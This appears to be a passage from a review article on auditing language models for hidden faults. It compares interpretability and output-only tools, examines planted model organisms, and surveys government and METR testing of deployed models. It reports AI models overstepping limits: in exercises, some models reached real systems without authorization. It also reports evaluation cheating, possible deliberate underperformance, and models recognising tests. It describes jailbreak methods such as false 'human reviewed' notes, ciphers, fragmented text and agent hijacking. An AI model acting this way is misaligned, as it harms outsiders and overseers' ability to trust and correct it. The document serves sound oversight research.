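| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Prefilling gave the best result when the explanations were accurate but made the auditor slightly worse when they were false. Gradients and relevance patching, a related way of tracing a decision back to the input, helped in all three cases. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

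Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can add. Let Y be the target's decision on a new case X, D the ten known decisions, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For the best possible auditor, the improvement in accuracy from having W is at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the explanation states the rule completely, this quantity is zero and no tool can help. A white-box tool can therefore seem useless because the black-box information was already sufficient, or seem useful because it was compared with a weak black-box method. The formula doesn't limit what a tool can do for an imperfect auditor, who may overlook something in the explanation that the tool makes obvious.

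What each tool measures helps explain why gradients succeeded. In this test, the auditor knows that the output to study is the choice between yes and no, so a gradient-based tool can compute how much each fact affects that choice. When the researchers split the variation in each tool's scores by cause, whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being examined, regardless of whether the model used it.

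Gradients helped more with finding the relevant facts than with predicting decisions, because they didn't reveal the exact thresholds in the rule. They helped most when the auditor had little other information. With three known decisions instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points when the explanation was missing or false. An AI agent then spent a day trying 78 variations of the auditor and gained only another point or two. The models were small and their rules very simple, but gradients gave a modest advantage in the case auditors worry about most, when a model gives a convincing but false explanation of its decisions.

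### How planted faults can flatter the tools

All these results come mainly from models that researchers altered on purpose, and the way they did it can leave traces that a natural fault would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 altered models and their originals on ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the planted behavior. At each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in activations over 10,000 texts:

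δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the altered model − hⱼ in the original)

Translating this average into words or steering the model with it revealed the subject of the training data, even though the average should have been uninformative if the two models had differed only in the planted situations. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words about cooking.

An agent that saw these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent with chat alone did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Minder and colleagues treat this apparent advantage for white-box access mainly as a warning, because when every training example is about one subject, the model can reduce its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Adding unrelated text to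 the single-subject training data removed most of the trace, and when there was as much unrelated text as planted material, no agent averaged better than 2 on a 5-point scale.

Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an early draft, they trained their models only on material related to the secret, and white-box tools were unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. After they added ten times as much unrelated conversation, the final results were much weaker. The *AuditBench* results also fit this explanation. White-box tools helped on one group of models trained on documents that all described the planted behavior, but not on models trained on an even mix of demonstrations and ordinary conversations.

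However, adding unrelated data doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the behavior harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

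Other changes to the training had much larger effects. Activation oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly. When the researchers trained a new model on the output of an altered one, the rate dropped to 16.3%, although the new model showed the behavior about as often. Building the behavior into one of the model's original training stages also made it hard to find. That method is closer to how a developer might introduce a fault by accident, which suggests that tests on the usual model organisms overstate how well white-box tools work.

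The best results in this study required the original model for comparison, so an auditor who has only the finished model would have to use weaker versions of these tools. The exact rates also may not apply to large models with serious faults, because the models tested had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food.

### How damaged models can handicap the tools

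Training that plants a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. The models scored 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. The researchers recovered much of the loss by planting the same rules again with preference training, which compares better and worse answers.

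The logit lens also tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*: the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain why the logit lens failed in *Pando*. The damage can also affect black-box methods. Some of the *Pando* models had learned to answer with a single word, and they wrote nothing when prefilling was used to elicit a reason.

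Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. For example, one version chose lower doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools they tried helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding a bias toward aggressive treatment of young patients. The effect of damage wasn't consistent in these models. Models with the racial bias showed more of it in their activations if they had kept more medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias showed less if they had kept more of their chat ability. These are correlations, and other differences between the models may explain them.

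Accidental faults can also affect a benchmark. In the first version of *AuditBench*, about 11% of the KTO training pairs rewarded the target model for writing a user's message instead of its own. The worst-affected model invented a user's reply in 66% of its responses. The figures above come from the corrected models.

Readable traces make white-box tools look better than they would on natural faults, while damage may make some of these tools look worse. No study has measured both effects on the same tools well enough to say which is larger. Black-box results may also be inflated, since the success of text completion on document-trained models may depend on a similarly artificial leak.

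### Testing on faults that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing tools on behavior they didn't plant in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests prefilled replies and user messages on models that avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the treatment of Falun Gong detainees in China.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test that works on both planted and natural behaviors. They train the suspect model on obvious examples of a behavior but let only a fraction p of the trainable weights change. They then compute

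R = (behavior score after training a fraction p) / (behavior score after training all of them)

A model that already has the behavior in some hidden situation should need fewer weights to show it everywhere, so R should be high even when p is small. In five pairs of models that differed only in a planted behavior, this test distinguished the altered model from its control, while ten attacks based on prefilling or role-play did not.

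An earlier search through many prompts had found cases where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claimed to have run code that it hadn't run, but none where it lashed out at users or recommended hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviors. The test therefore agreed with the search without using the prompts the search had found.

Kane and colleagues also tried their method on a smaller set of *AuditBench* models, based on Qwen3 14B. They filtered the models by how clearly each showed its planted behavior compared with the original, then tested seven. The method distinguished those seven from the original, even when the training examples were only related to the planted behavior rather than direct examples of it. They haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit, and an auditor has to suspect a behavior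 before collecting examples of it.

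## What testers of deployed models report

Faults that researchers plant can leave artificial traces, so tests of models that companies have released, or are about to release, should be more realistic. Since 2025, developers, government institutes and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have published accounts of such tests. The testers usually had more access than a customer, but they tended to get several extra privileges together, few of which involved gradients or activations. Judging what internal access contributed therefore requires matching each finding with the privilege that helped produce it.

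### Government testers with more than public access

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described work with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's search for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about the classifiers that monitor conversations and others about product configurations that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

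Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They also used ciphers and split harmful text into fragments that looked harmless. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the flaw. The testers built an automated system that turned a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one.

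The table lists the privileges that the two companies describe.

| Privilege | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to both institutes | How it can help a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | Yes | Yes | Find flaws before release |
| Models with some or all protections removed | Yes | Yes | Work on the model and its filters separately |
| Internal policies or safeguard designs | Yes | Yes | Decide where to look |
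| Reasoning written by the safety monitor | Yes | Not mentioned | See why the monitor missed or caught an attack |
| Scores from the classifiers | Not mentioned | Yes | Tell which failed attempts came close |
| Account bans switched off | Yes | Not mentioned | Continue after the system flags an attack |

Neither company mentions giving testers a model's weights, activations or gradients. The closest they came was sharing classifier scores, which come from a filter rather than the model itself. These scores were probably still valuable, because ordinary customers can see only whether the filter blocked something.

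The attacks in these accounts worked through the content of the conversation, so a customer could in principle have discovered them. The testers' privileged access made them easier to find. OpenAI writes that UK AISI found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to find without its access and expertise. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

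By the end of the work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A customer who tried this would probably have been banned before finishing. An output-only test under ordinary account rules would therefore probably have missed these late failures because of the bans, not because the testers lacked information about the model's internals. A team that saw only text but was exempt from bans might have found them.

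CAISI's main finding depended even less on privileged information. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Gradients might have helped with the hijacking, but they would have been little help in finding the ordinary software flaws that made it dangerous.

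### Failures found in transcripts

Records of what a model did revealed other failures. In 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

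The failure consisted of the model's actions, so nobody needed access to its activations to notice it. The testing conditions mattered more than this access. A customer using a version with cyber safeguards might never have seen the behavior, and the same actions couldn't have reached outsiders from a sealed network.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed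 the omission while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This kind of evidence is hard to place on the scale from black-box to white-box access. The transcripts contain only what the models read, wrote and did, but no outsider could have collected them through a chat window. An evaluator with the weights but not the logs might also have missed the incidents, since reproducing them would have required the same configuration mistake. Anthropic needed complete records and a reliable way to search them, and the first search was not reliable enough.

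Developers also often withhold a model's written reasoning from customers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR had an AI system review this reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Output-only testing could have caught some of the cheating, such as when a program exploits a flaw in its test. It would have revealed much less about deliberate underperformance. In the UK institute's auditing game, one model's intentional mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. However, reading the reasoning helps only if the model writes down what it is doing, and a model that had learned to hide its intentions might not. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and some of its confidence that the results weren't misleading depended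 on trusting OpenAI's answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews developers' arguments about their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

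Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR, the main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect a problem if the model could tell it was being tested.

If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, more transcripts from similar tests will only show more good behavior. A tester who could read the activations might be able to see whether the model represents a conversation as a test, which is one of the strongest reasons to want access to a deployed model's internals. The earlier evidence gives this idea limited support, since the white-box tools in *AuditBench* helped least with the models that were best at hiding their behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations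 more often than the company believes.

Anthropic's Risk Report argues in detail that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, based on experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process and the results of the alignment assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

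Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but didn't reverse their overall judgment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so it doesn't show what they would have found by testing the models, with or without access to their internals.

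METR had much more access for two reviews in November 2026 of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviews concern the pace of research rather than hidden faults, but they show how little evidence from privileged access may reach the public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it notes that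 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't assess for themselves.

Access appears to have made METR more confident in at least one case. In early 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR (2026) later said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Because both had changed, the improvement can't be attributed to access alone.

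### Missing comparisons and selective publication

None of these accounts compares the privileged testers with a similar team that saw only outputs. UK AISI differed from an ordinary customer in skill, time, information and contact with the developer's engineers, as well as in what it could see. A useful experiment would give groups of equally skilled testers the same number of hours. One group would have a chat window and an exemption from bans. Another would also have documentation and filter scores, and a third would have the weights as well. The organizers could then count the distinct failures each group found and how many of those the other groups missed.

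The published record is also selective. UK AISI and NIST acknowledged the 2025 collaborations in brief statements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The most detailed public accounts of what the government testers found therefore come from the companies they tested. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to leave out flaws that attackers could still exploit. They also had an interest in presenting flaws they had fixed, and less reason to describe tests in which no flaws were found. As a result, readers can't calculate from these posts how often a given type of privileged access leads to finding a flaw.

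The selection hasn't kept out all unfavorable findings. UK AISI published its own report on the Mythos 5 incident more than two months before Anthropic's assessment appeared. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and wrote that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review of its misalignment argument, and it made no redactions.

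Developers also judge their own methods. Anthropic trains the models, designs the alignment assessment, runs the monitoring and decides what the results mean. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct by Claude models, and its August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment argument. The reviewing model could miss a problem if it shares a blind spot with the model under review.

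Outside reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but even an auditor with full access to the weights would find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

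### Who gets access

The European Union's code of practice asks only for "appropriate" access, so an evaluator and a developer could disagree about whether the evaluator needs activations and gradients as well as an unfiltered model. Developers collaborate with the British and American institutes voluntarily, so a developer can change the terms.

Anthropic recently expanded one evaluator's access and reduced another's. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, and it cannot veto what they publish about risk. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under the older terms. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its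 release, when only selected US organizations could use the model. UK AISI could still find problems after the release, but it could not influence the safeguards beforehand.

Independent researchers can lose even black-box access. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues, who developed the output-only attack IHO, even though they had a research grant. They say a good attack should need few queries, partly because a developer may flag an attacker who sends too many. Testers without special permission have to send few enough queries to avoid being flagged, but UK AISI could continue testing because OpenAI had switched off bans for it.
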